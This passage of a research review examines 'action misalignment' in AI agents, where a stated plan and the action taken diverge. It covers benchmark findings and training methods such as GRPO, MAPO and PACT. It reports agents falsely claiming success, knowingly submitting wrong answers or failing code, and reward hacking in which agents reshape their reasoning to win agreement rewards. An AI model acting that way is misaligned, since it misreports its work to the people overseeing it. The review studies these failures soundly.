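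The two counts together suggest that many early stops were deliberate. Even if all 233 false claims came from runs that stopped early, at least two-thirds of the 744 early finishes included no clear claim of completion. In those runs, the agent may have openly handed over unfinished work because it did not know how to continue, in which case its action followed its plan, though the plan was poor.

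In a further experiment that supports this, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. If the models had often stopped by mistake despite a correct plan, they should have kept doing so with the supplied steps.

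### What the reasoning shows at the final step

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, come closer to testing for action misalignment because they examined the reasoning behind submitted answers. They took programming and database tasks and removed or obscured information the agent needed. For example, a database question might refer to "quick pit stops" without stating how short a quick stop is. The agent should notice the gap and ask a simulated person for the missing information. In a comparison condition, it had no way to ask.

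A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted the failures by type. In one type, the agent submits its output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. Trinh and colleagues report that this type made up 9 of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 "alignment" failures (45%) on database tasks. Alignment failures are those in which the agent pursues the wrong goal or makes up information. The judge also recorded 137 failures of other kinds for the same model on those tasks.

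These nine cases are also weak evidence of action misalignment, because they come from the condition where the agent could not ask for help. In the typical example, Claude reasons that the task is impossible and submits an empty result. It has no way to obtain the missing information, so submitting may be what it planned to do.

The results are more informative for the database tasks, where the agent could ask questions. On these tasks, the judge found 37 cases of knowingly submitting a bad answer among 551 recorded failures across the four models in this analysis. Even if all 37 contradicted a plan to ask or keep working, that would be only about 7% of the failures. The true share could be much lower, since the label requires only that the agent had evidence of a problem, not that it planned to do something else.

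On programming tasks, agents submitted code despite failed tests, but Trinh and colleagues found no case of a model stating that the task was impossible. Ignoring a failed test is a serious error, but it does not show that the agent had a correct plan.

Other error counts separate stopping from mismatches in a way that hides any overlap. MAST, a widely used classification of failures in systems of several agents, comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it has 14 categories and a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives these shares for three of the categories:

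| MAST category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |

*Think Locally* presents these figures as results for its own agents, though they may be carried over from MAST's original data. In either case, the two categories of stopping problems together make up 18.6% of failures, a substantial share. The figures don't measure how many of these cases contradicted the agent's reasoning, or how many of the mismatches involved an action that ends the task.

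The mismatch category also includes cases in which the reasoning was wrong. *EDGE* (2026) uses MAST's categories to trace errors in multi-agent systems, so its repair instructions allow a change to either the reasoning or the action.

None of the studies above compares how often a correct plan leads to a wrong action on steps where the agent should stop and on steps where it should continue. That comparison is needed to show that action misalignment is concentrated in terminating actions. None of them tests the same agent before and after fine-tuning either, which would show whether training changes the difference.

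### Why terminating actions might fail

Even if stopping is no more error-prone than any other action, it can cause a large share of failed tasks. An agent usually has many chances to stop too early. If it has a 2% chance of stopping wrongly at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 15 steps is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

This means 26% of 15-step episodes and 55% of 40-step episodes would end early. Agents can often recover from wrong clicks that are equally rare.

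The agents with a verified route in BABA-Bench must have stopped wrongly at a much lower rate than this. If Gemini 3.7 Flash's runs with the route took about 40 steps, its 91.5% pass rate allows at most a 0.2% chance per step of stopping wrongly. A fixed rate of accidental stops therefore does not explain why so many of its ordinary runs ended early.

One proposed reason for stopping errors is that terminating actions are rare in training data. A recorded task of 15 steps contains only one example of stopping. This could lead an agent to stop too seldom, as InternVL did, but it does not explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made so many premature reports. Stopping is also not especially rare in some agent data. It was the correct action in 11–17% of steps in the phone benchmarks. General models have also had extensive practice giving final answers in ordinary conversations.

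A proper test would train copies of one agent on the same tasks with different numbers of stopping examples, then compare the results. None of these studies does this. StateAlign, whose training included examples of when to stop, made too few tool calls less often, but its training also differed in several other ways.

An agent that stops too early receives no later observation that could correct the mistake. This explains why the error is serious, but not why the agent makes it. It also makes early stops look more common in studies of failed runs, because agents can recover from many other mistakes before the run ends. It cannot explain why agents continue after finishing a task, since they keep receiving observations.

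More feedback may sometimes help. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Advani on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated users. False claims of success caused 45–48% of failures in the parts where only the agent could change the environment, but 3% in the part where the user could change it too. This may be because a user who tries a fix can report that it did not work, although the tasks may also differ in other ways. A second chance is not always enough, however. In Trinh and colleagues' programming tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex resubmitted its work several times, even after the system prompted it to reconsider.

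A third explanation is that agents default to the terminating action when they don't know what else to do. Claude Sonnet 4's reports in VIGIL fit this explanation well, because they hardly depended on whether it had reached the goal. The early finishes in BABA-Bench and the empty answers to impossible database questions also fit.

An agent can exit by default without falsely claiming success. VIGIL let agents report "fail", yet in episodes where Claude Sonnet 4 had not reached the goal, about 95% of its reports claimed success. Either it believed it had succeeded or it tended to claim success regardless. If an agent decides to give up and then stops, its action matches its plan, so a default exit is not always action misalignment.

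### Asking separately whether to stop

An early remedy was to separate the decision to stop from the model's ordinary choice of action. Goetting, Singh and Loquercio (2024), in *End-to-End Navigation with Vision-Language Models*, did this in a system that searches simulated homes for objects such as a sofa or a television. At each step, Gemini Flash chose a direction from numbered arrows drawn on the camera image. A separate prompt showed the model an image of the scene and asked it to describe what it saw and answer 1 if it was close to the target or 0 if not.

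Goetting and colleagues asked the question separately for two reasons. The arrows cluttered the image and made it harder to interpret, and they did not want choosing a direction to interfere with deciding whether to stop. They also required two "stop" answers in a row. After the first, the system turned off the parts that encouraged exploration so that the agent would not move away before the second check.

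Requiring an agent to answer "stop" twice in a row before it ends a task can greatly reduce accidental stops if the errors are independent. With a 2% chance of a wrong "stop" at each of 15 steps, the chance of at least one is 26%, while the chance of two in a row is about 0.5%. The benefit is much smaller if the model repeats a mistake because its view has barely changed. The rule also makes correct stops harder, because the model has to recognise the target twice.

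The system still stopped too early in 13.9% of runs, when it was between 1 and 1.5 metres from the target. The program acted directly on the model's answers, so these were errors of judgment, probably about distance, rather than correct judgments followed by the wrong action. Asking a separate question can prevent a mismatch between the answer and the action, but it helps only when the answer is right. InferAct, which checks an agent's final action before it takes effect, also depends on a model's judgment.

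## Training with a reward for agreement between reasoning and action

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for taking the correct action, regardless of the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Some researchers have therefore added a second reward for actions that match the reasoning. In one phone agent, this cut the share of steps where its action contradicted its reasoning from 26.7% to 16.3%. But the agent took slightly fewer correct actions overall, so the reward probably did not correct many cases of action misalignment.

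### One reward for the whole response

Several of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO compares several of a model's own responses to the same situation:

1. The model writes a group of responses, each with its own reasoning and action.
2. A scoring rule gives each response a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The result is the response's advantage.
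4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If r is a response's reward, then

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Under outcome supervision, every token in a response gets the same advantage (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). The reasoning therefore gets the same credit or blame as the action.

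In the earlier online form example, the right next step is to submit. Suppose the scoring rule gives 0.5 points for a readable response and 2 more for the right action.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to submit, clicks Submit | 2.5 | +0.87 |
| Plans to scroll, clicks Submit | 2.5 | +0.87 |
| Plans to submit, scrolls | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Plans to scroll, scrolls | 0.5 | −0.87 |

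The mean reward is 1.5, and every reward is 1 point above or below it. The sample standard deviation, which Cai and colleagues use, is √(4/3), or about 1.15. Dividing each 1-point difference by 1.15 gives advantages of about +0.87 and −0.87. The population formula would give +1 and −1.

In this group, training encourages each plan once and discourages it once, so it favors neither the correct plan nor the wrong one. In practice, correct plans lead to right actions more often than wrong plans do, so training should usually favor them, but every case of action misalignment weakens that effect.

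Training on outcomes gives the actions a clearer signal. After a plan to submit, it makes clicking Submit more likely and scrolling less likely, which directly counteracts action misalignment. But it also makes clicking Submit more likely after a plan to scroll. The agent may learn to click Submit on screens of this kind regardless of its plan, and could then do so wrongly on a similar screen where the form is incomplete.

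The process-supervision variant of GRPO rewards intermediate steps as well as the outcome. It could give the plan and the action different rewards, but it needs a reliable way to score the plan.

### When the reasoning itself gets worse

Rewarding only the action can also damage the reasoning. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the vision-language model LLaVA 7B to play 24 points, a card game in which the player must use all four cards in a formula that equals 24. At each step, the model sees a picture of the cards and the formula so far, then adds a number or an operator. It earns 10 points for a correct formula and loses 1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula.

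The researchers used PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a separately trained value function instead of a group average. The model's reasoning soon lost variety and stopped relating to the cards, which Wei and colleagues call thought collapse. At two points in training, in quite different situations, the model wrote that it should append 10 to the formula and then did so. A 13-billion-parameter model declined in the same way, and doubling the training time did not help.

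In that example, the plan is wrong and the action follows it. The result is good evidence that training on outcomes can make plans worse, but it does not show that correct plans led to wrong actions more often. Thought collapse was rare in three easier card tasks, which take only a few steps.

The setup may have contributed. When the model's text contained no readable action, the program picked a random legal one, so some rewards depended on moves the text had not named.

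To prevent the collapse, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o check each piece of reasoning and rewrite it if it was wrong. GPT-4o could also run a program that found formulas equal to 24. The agent learned to reproduce the corrected reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning continued to train its actions.

| Model or training | Games won |
|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% |
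| Rewards for actions only | 2.5% |
| Corrected reasoning only | 11.0% |
| Corrected reasoning and rewards for actions (GTR) | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o with the same program | 13.5% |

GTR also did better on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Its success rate peaked at 17% during training, compared with a peak of 4% for rewards alone.

Much of the gain may come from teaching the agent to play the game. The correcting model had access to solutions, and performance did not improve when the researchers removed its program. Phasing out the corrections during training also eliminated most of the benefit, and the collapse could return.

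A numerical score for reasoning worked less well than rewritten text. When a judge model rated the agent's output, the agent earned somewhat more points per game but did not win more often. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A reward for agreement carries the same risk because it is also a single number.

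Another experiment fine-tuned the agent on whole responses, including both the reasoning and the action. This worked poorly, partly because GPT-4o sometimes approved actions that contradicted the reasoning.

### Rewarding an answer that the reasoning contradicts

A mistaken reward can lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between two answers during training. In the example, the model repeatedly calculates that a triangle's area is 24 cm² and then writes 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", but still gives 48 as its final answer.

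The correct answer was 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48 because the answer key was wrong. Anthropic suggests that this caused the conflict. Its researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, and found a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement. In the notation p(a | x, z), the problem x raised the probability of 48, while the reasoning z raised the probability of 24.

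This is close to action misalignment in a terminating action, but it isn't a perfect example because the model's output also includes statements that it will write 48.

Anthropic did not see this distressed form of the behaviour in ordinary pilot use. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic revised its explanation because the behaviour also occurred with variable names in code. It now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences in general, not only those from wrong answer keys. It estimates that the behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, a rate around 70% lower than for Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovered.

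Phone agents could face a similar conflict when several actions would work but the training data accepts only one. An agent that plans a valid alternative would get the full reward only by abandoning its plan. Zhang and colleagues found that many supposed errors were valid alternatives, but their analysis does not show that training on such data causes action misalignment.

### A score for agreement

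*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* adds to GRPO a reward for agreement between the agent's reasoning and its action. The researchers trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,000 ordinary phone steps and 1,947 "trap" steps. They made the traps by hiding or altering part of the screen or changing the instruction, so that the recorded action no longer made sense. On these steps, the agent should abstain from the recorded action, for example by pressing Back or Home. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

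A program searches the reasoning for signs of the intended action, such as typing, tapping, scrolling or going back. It gives an agreement score, s, from −1 to 1. The score is positive if the action matches the stated intention, about 0 if the reasoning is too vague to check, and negative if the two conflict. The researchers convert this score to a reward between 0 and 1 and combine it with a reward for the right action:

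agreement reward = (s + 1) / 2

total reward = 0.85 × action reward + 0.15 × agreement reward

If the program gives the highest or lowest score in each case, the four responses to the online form earn these rewards:

| Response | Action reward | Agreement reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to submit, clicks Submit | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Plans to scroll, clicks Submit | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.70 |
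| Plans to submit, scrolls | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Plans to scroll, scrolls | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.70 |

With the agreement reward, the agent gets a higher reward for a right action when its reasoning supports that action. But a response with a correct plan and a wrong action gets the lowest reward, lower than a response that carries out a wrong plan. GRPO applies this penalty to the correct plan as well as to the wrong action.

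The program can also miss some mismatches. The paper describes it as checking two action arguments, typed text and swipe direction, and doesn't mention where a tap lands. An agent that planned to tap Send but tapped Delete could score well for agreement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent works out that it must add "00" to a number and then taps the wrong part of the keypad.

### When every response earns the same reward

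If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. This happens often with actions such as pressing Back, which are usually either right or wrong. As the phone agent trained with ordinary GRPO, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%.

The guided advantage estimator addresses this by adding two artificial rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before calculating the mean and standard deviation. If all eight responses in a group earn 0, the two extra values make the mean 0.1 and the population standard deviation 0.3, so each response gets an advantage of −0.1 / 0.3 ≈ −0.33.

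The estimator also raises the standard deviation to a power that depends on how much the rewards vary. This enlarges the advantages in groups with similar rewards and shrinks them in groups with very different ones. With the paper's standard settings, −0.33 becomes about −0.38.

The model can then learn from groups that ordinary GRPO can't use, but training still doesn't distinguish the plan from the action. If all eight responses name the right step and then take a wrong one, the estimator makes the correct plan less likely along with the wrong action.

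### Fewer contradictions, but hardly any more right actions

The researchers tested each version of the agent on 954 ordinary steps and 677 trap steps. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers both kinds of step.

| Training | Right action, ordinary steps | Right action, trap steps | Reasoning and action conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 13.9 | 59.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.6 | 71.2 | 27.6 |
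| Then GRPO, action reward only | 66.1 | 76.8 | 26.7 |
| Then GRPO with agreement reward | 64.4 | 78.3 | 16.3 |
| Then guided estimator, action reward only | 66.4 | 78.6 | 23.0 |
| Then guided estimator with agreement reward | 65.6 | 80.2 | 17.2 |

Most of the improvement on traps came from supervised fine-tuning, which also halved the rate of contradictions. This before-and-after comparison of the same model somewhat supports the view that untrained agents are more prone to mismatches. But fine-tuning may also have made the reasoning more uniform and therefore easier for the program to read. The starting rate of 59% is suspiciously high, given how many false mismatches phrase-matching produced in Wang's poker tests.

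With ordinary GRPO, adding the agreement reward removed contradictions from about 169 of the 1,631 test steps. But the number of right actions fell from 1,151 to 1,144, with 10 more on traps and 17 fewer on ordinary steps. With the guided estimator, the reward removed about 95 contradictions, and the number of right actions rose by only 4.

If most of those contradictions had been correct plans followed by wrong actions, and training had corrected the actions, the agent should have taken many more right actions. More likely, the agent changed its reasoning to match its actions, or many of the contradictions were harmless or false alarms. The same program supplied the reward and the measurement, so the agent may also have learned to phrase its reasoning in a way the program could match.

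The effect on terminating actions is unclear. The share of trap steps on which the agent failed to abstain fell from 12.3% to 10.3% when the researchers added the agreement reward to GRPO. The paper defines trap steps as those where the agent should end the task, but elsewhere it describes every trap step as requiring a system button. The figures may therefore measure failures to press Back or Home rather than failures to stop.

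The training also transferred poorly to ordinary steps from another dataset. The agent trained on AITZ and tested on AndroidControl succeeded on 50.7% of ordinary steps, compared with 61.5% for the untrained model. The agent trained on AndroidControl and tested on AITZ succeeded on 35.1%, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model. In both tests, the trained agent still did far better than the untrained model on traps.

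### Checking a crop against its description

The result of an action is sometimes a better check than the wording of the plan. In *Walk the Talk*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about detailed images by cropping and zooming. In one example, an agent trained with GRPO has to find the colour of a small helmet. It writes that it needs to zoom in on the motorcycle, but crops an unrelated area and wrongly answers "white". If it had guessed the colour correctly, a reward based only on the answer would have reinforced the bad crop.

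Their method, multimodal agentic policy optimization (MAPO), requires the agent to write a short label with each crop, describing what it expects to see. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then compares the label with the crop. If the agent makes T crops and z is the match for crop number t, the score for the whole attempt is

image score = (1 / T) · sum of 0.95^(T − t) · z

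With three crops, the weights are about 0.90, 0.95 and 1, so poor early crops count slightly less. Dividing by T prevents the agent from raising its score simply by making more crops. The method calculates separate group advantages for the answer and the image score, then combines them:

advantage = answer advantage + 0.4 × image advantage

Yang and colleagues also limit the length of the labels and require specific descriptions. Without this requirement, agents tend to write labels such as "object", which reveal little about what they intended to find.

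MAPO can detect a crop in the wrong place, which a check of action types would miss. But it compares the crop with the agent's label for it and does not check either against the earlier reasoning. An agent could plan to inspect a motorcycle, then crop a road sign, label it "road sign" and receive a high image score.

MAPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO when both started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. It scored 79.8% against 77.8% on HR-Bench and 89.5% against 88.6% on V*, two tests of fine visual detail. The difference in stability was larger. The GRPO agent eventually stopped calling its tools correctly, while the MAPO agent kept improving. Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this, but it assumes that the image score is a less noisy measure of good reasoning than the final answer.

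The MAPO paper does not report how often the model's reasoning named one part of the image but the crop showed another. The gains could come partly from better grounding, so they do not establish how much MAPO reduced action misalignment.

### Changing the plan to fit the action

An agent can satisfy an agreement reward by changing its plan to justify a wrong action. Cai and colleagues raise this objection, and the phone agent's results suggest that it is a serious problem when agreement carries too much weight. The researchers varied that weight while using the guided estimator:

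| Weight on agreement | Right action, ordinary steps | Right action, trap steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 78.6% |
| 0.15 | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 0.5 | 60.4% | 82.3% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 77.4% |

When trained only with a reward for agreement between reasoning and action, the agent chose the right type of action on 98.2% of trap steps but only 6.0% of ordinary ones. It had probably learned to press a system button at almost every step. An agent that plans to go back and then presses Back satisfies this reward whether or not going back is useful.

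When the agreement reward has a weight of 0.15, the action reward makes the agent less likely to change a correct plan to fit a wrong action. An agent whose action contradicts a correct plan receives a reward of 0. Changing the plan to match the action raises the reward to 0.15, while correcting the action raises it to 1. The agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to correct the action, provided that it sometimes produces the right one during training.

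On difficult steps, it may never do so. Suppose all four responses in a group take wrong actions, but two follow wrong plans and two contradict correct ones. Their rewards are 0.15, 0.15, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +0.87 for the responses with wrong plans and −0.87 for those with correct plans. The guided estimator would discourage all four responses, but it would discourage those with correct plans more.

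We don't know how often this happened in the phone agent, because the researchers did not report whether its plans became more or less accurate. A more direct test would give each version of the agent the same correct plan and count how often it carried the plan out. Cai and colleagues protect the correct plan during training and correct only the action that follows it, which avoids rewarding agreement for its own sake.

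## Training that keeps a correct plan and corrects only the action

When an agent states a correct plan and then takes the wrong action, training should ideally change the action and leave the plan alone. PACT, a method Cai and colleagues developed for phone and desktop agents, tries to do this. It raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on live phone tasks from 60.3% to 69.0%. On recorded steps, however, the agent took barely more correct actions than before. The most direct evidence that PACT reduces action misalignment comes from only 23 steps, all with the same kind of error.

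### Penalties that fall on the wrong part

GRPO penalises a correct plan along with the wrong action that follows it, as in the online form example. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that write code.

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often training penalises good steps in search agents, which answer questions through several rounds of searching. For each question, they collected the documents that successful attempts had found. They counted a step in a failed attempt as likely correct if all the documents it retrieved were in that collection. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the penalised steps were likely correct.

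The remedy reduces the penalty in proportion to the share of useful documents. If two of a step's three documents are in the collection, only a third of the penalty remains. But the same reduced penalty applies to both the step's reasoning and its search query, so the method can't correct a bad query without also penalizing a good plan.

Training on outcomes can also penalise a correct action for mistakes in later reasoning. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined agents that use tools to solve maths problems. Failed attempts contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, so in most training batches the penalties on tool calls outweighed the rewards. As training continued, the agent called tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. This kind of training might therefore make an agent worse at carrying out its plans, even if the plans stay good.

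### Selecting the failures to correct

PACT uses a recorded reference action to decide which part of a response was wrong. A program estimates the three judgments T, A and C, and selects a response according to this rule:

E = 1 if J = 1, T = 1, A = 0 and C = 0

E = 0 otherwise

J is 1 if the program can judge the response. The other conditions require that the plan matches the reference, the action does not, and the action differs from the plan. Responses with E = 0 go through ordinary GRPO training.

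The program looks for the plan in the last four sentences of the reasoning, starting from the end. It accepts only a single explicit next action and rejects negated plans and plans with several steps. A plan to tap must include both coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 999.

Suppose the right action is to tap Send at (900, 950). The agent writes that it will tap Send at (900, 950), but it taps the emoji button at (100, 950). The three judgments are:

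- **T = 1**, because the planned point is close enough to the reference point. The limit is 7% of the screen's shorter side, or about 76 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels wide.
- **A = 0**, because the actual tap is about 865 pixels from the reference point.
- **C = 0**, because the actual tap is more than one unit on the 0–999 scale from the planned point.

The response is therefore eligible (E = 1).

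Requiring coordinates in the plan makes missed taps much less ambiguous. If an agent writes the wrong coordinates for Send, the grounding error is in the plan, so T = 0 and the program does not select the response. The responses it does select are closer to action misalignment than the execution gap on phones is.

### Protecting the plan

Cai and colleagues' scoring rule gives 0.5 points for a readable response, 1 point for the right type of action, and up to 1 more for the right place. A correct tap on Send earns 2.5 points. A mistaken tap on the emoji button still earns 1.5, because the response is readable and a tap is the right type of action.

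PACT samples eight responses to each situation, but this example uses four for simplicity. If three responses tap Send and one taps the emoji button, the mean reward is 2.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. Each successful response gets an advantage of +0.5, and the failed one gets −1.5.

For an eligible response, PACT changes the advantage of the tokens that state the plan:

plan advantage = max(response advantage, 0)

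In the example, this is max(−1.5, 0) = 0. The failed response now has different advantages for its different parts:

| Part of the failed response | Ordinary GRPO | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the plan | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Plan to tap Send at (900, 950) | −1.5 | 0 |
| Tap at (100, 950) | −1.5 | −1.5, plus a separate correction |

This removes the penalty on the plan but does not add a reward. The reasoning that led to the plan still gets the full penalty.

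The protection is also incomplete because all the tokens depend on the same model parameters, so penalising the action can change the probability of the plan. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a related effect in maths training, where penalising wrong responses could make correct ones less likely.

### Correcting the action after the same reasoning

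The ordinary penalty makes the wrong tap less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it. PACT therefore creates a second version of the response, with the same reasoning followed by the reference action. It then trains the model to prefer the reference action to the one it emitted:

correction loss = sum over selected responses of w · (s⁻ − s⁺)

Given the agent's reasoning, s⁺ is the log probability of the reference action and s⁻ is that of the wrong action. Training reduces the loss by raising s⁺ and lowering s⁻.

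The weight w depends on how the model's preference has changed since reinforcement learning began:

w = (λβ / B) · σ(β · m)

m = (s⁻ now − s⁻ at the start) − (s⁺ now − s⁺ at the start)

"Now" means just before the current update. A positive m means the model has moved towards the wrong action since the start. B is the number of sampled responses in the batch, which is 128 for the phone agent. λ sets the strength of the correction, and β sets how much the weight responds to m. Both are 0.1. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

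Suppose these are the log probabilities of the two taps:

| | At the start | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Tap on Send (s⁺) | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Tap on the emoji button (s⁻) | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Then m = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.52. The weight is 0.01 / 128 × 0.52, or about 0.00004, and the loss for this response is twice that. The weight changes slowly with m because β is small. Even if m were 10, σ would rise only to 0.73, so every selected failure gets a fairly similar correction.

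PACT can correct responses with correct plans even when every response in the group earns the same low reward and GRPO has no training signal, because its correction doesn't depend on the other responses. Unlike a reward for agreement between plan and action, it also doesn't encourage the agent to change a correct plan to fit a wrong action.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) similarly trains a model to prefer an expert's action over a mistake it is likely to make in the same situation. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on simulated retail customer service from 21.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.4%, about the same as GRPO's 40.0%. The method does not hold the model's reasoning fixed, so the improvement may come from better decisions rather than closer agreement between plans and actions.

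### Four versions of the same agent

Cai and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, from the same fine-tuned model to show what each part of PACT adds. "Action repair" corrects any wrong action that does not end the task, even when the plan is also wrong. "Repair with selection" corrects only eligible responses. PACT does the same and also protects their plans.

They tested the phone agents on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in a live phone environment. They trained separate desktop agents in the same way and tested them on OSWorld's 369 tasks.

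| Version | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 60.34% (70 tasks) | 40.92% (151 tasks) |
| Action repair | 61.21% (71) | 41.19% (152) |
| Repair with selection | 62.93% (73) | 42.55% (157) |
| PACT | 68.97% (80) | 44.17% (163) |

Correcting every wrong action helped very little. On AndroidWorld, most of the improvement came from adding plan protection. On OSWorld, selection and plan protection helped about equally.

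Cai and colleagues report only one trained agent for each version and platform, so the differences of 10 tasks out of 116 and 12 out of 369 could be partly due to chance. The four versions ranked in the same order on both platforms, though, which makes it less likely that chance explains the whole pattern.

Better aim explains part of the improvement over the original agent. On the phone section of ScreenSpot, the original agent hit 91.8% of targets, and the three versions with repair hit 95.4–96.0%. The agent with action repair alone hit as many targets as PACT but solved nine fewer AndroidWorld tasks, so aim does not explain the difference between those two.

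### Whether actions matched plans more often

The researchers also compared plans and actions on 8,444 recorded steps from AndroidControl. The agent received only the overall goal in one setting and also received an instruction for the current step in the other. The consistency rate is the share of judgeable steps on which the action matched the plan.

| Version | Goal only | Goal and step instruction |
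|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 83.71% | 86.39% |
| Action repair | 80.04% | 78.47% |
| Repair with selection | 86.43% | 88.14% |
| PACT | 89.74% | 87.56% |

Action repair without selection made consistency worse in both settings. It trains the model to take the right action even after a plan that calls for a different one, which may teach the model to rely less on its plans. This result supports correcting an action only when the plan before it was right.

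PACT's improvement is smaller than these rates suggest, because the program could judge fewer of its responses. Counting all 8,444 steps gives a different picture:

| Setting and version | Action matched the plan | Action contradicted the plan | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only, original | 6,879 | 1,339 | 226 |
| Goal only, PACT | 7,046 | 806 | 592 |
| With step instruction, original | 7,182 | 1,131 | 131 |
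| With step instruction, PACT | 7,155 | 1,017 | 272 |

With only the goal, PACT had 533 fewer contradictions but just 167 more matches. The number of responses that the program could not judge rose by 366. With step instructions, PACT had slightly fewer matches than the original. Some of the unclear responses may have been consistent, so PACT may have helped more than the match counts suggest. The program's false alarms also make the number of real contradictions uncertain in every version.

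### Keeping actions that were already right

Training that corrects some actions can damage others. Cai and colleagues compared each new version with the original agent on the same recorded steps:

| Setting and version | Right actions kept | Errors corrected | New errors | Net change in right actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only, action repair | 87.89% | 669 | 638 | +31 |
| Goal only, repair with selection | 86.34% | 591 | 720 | −129 |
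| Goal only, PACT | 89.51% | 631 | 553 | +78 |
| With step instruction, action repair | 90.03% | 436 | 656 | −220 |
| With step instruction, repair with selection | 89.07% | 380 | 719 | −339 |
| With step instruction, PACT | 92.37% | 476 | 502 | −26 |

Adding plan protection to repair with selection produced 207 more correct actions in the first setting and 313 more in the second. This is good evidence that protection prevents some of the damage that repair causes.

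Compared with the original agent, however, PACT took only 78 more right actions out of 8,444 in one setting and 26 fewer in the other. These differences are too small to be a simple explanation for the gain on AndroidWorld. Repair with selection took fewer right actions than the original agent in both settings, yet it solved three more AndroidWorld tasks.

One possible reason is that only one reference action counts as correct at each recorded step, while any route that works counts in a live task. A few steps can also determine whether a whole task succeeds. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent had to copy a receipt to another folder. PACT selected the folder, confirmed the copy and finished at step 15, while the version without plan protection kept typing the folder's name until it ran out of steps. But that version may have planned to type the name, so better plans could explain part of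 PACT's advantage on live tasks.

### Giving the agent its own plan again

To isolate how the agent turns a plan into an action, Cai and colleagues used 23 recorded steps on which the original agent had stated a correct plan but then launched an app instead. In one, it planned to tap the search icon in Google News but launched an app. People checked the plans and actions against the screenshots, so these are much clearer cases of action misalignment than the ones the program counted.

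The researchers gave every version the same instruction, screenshot and original reasoning, and each version generated only the action. In a second condition, each version wrote its own reasoning as well as the action.

| Version | Right action after the original plan | Right action after its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 13 of 23 | 0 of 23 (selected for failure) |
| Action repair | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
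| Repair with selection | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| PACT | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

The original agent still failed on 10 steps with its correct plan in context, so better planning could not have fixed those failures. In the notation p(a | x, z), every version received the same situation x and reasoning z, so the improvement must have come from how the model generated the action a.

The original agent succeeded on 13 steps that it had previously failed. This is unexpected because Cai and colleagues used no random sampling, so the same input should have produced the same action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, points out that giving a model its earlier text does not restore its exact internal state, which can add noise. If small differences were enough to change the action, the model may have been close to choosing correctly the first time.

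Comparing 13 with 23 is therefore more informative than comparing 0 with 22, but it still favours PACT because the researchers chose steps on which the original agent had failed. A more balanced test would also include steps on which PACT contradicts its own correct plan, and would give those plans to both agents.

We also can't tell whether PACT follows plans more closely or just recognises the right action more often. The plan, the screenshot and the step instruction all pointed to the same action, so an agent that ignored the plan could still have scored 23 out of 23. Giving the agent a different but equally valid plan would distinguish the two, much as Okcu and colleagues did by transplanting reasoning in the maze.

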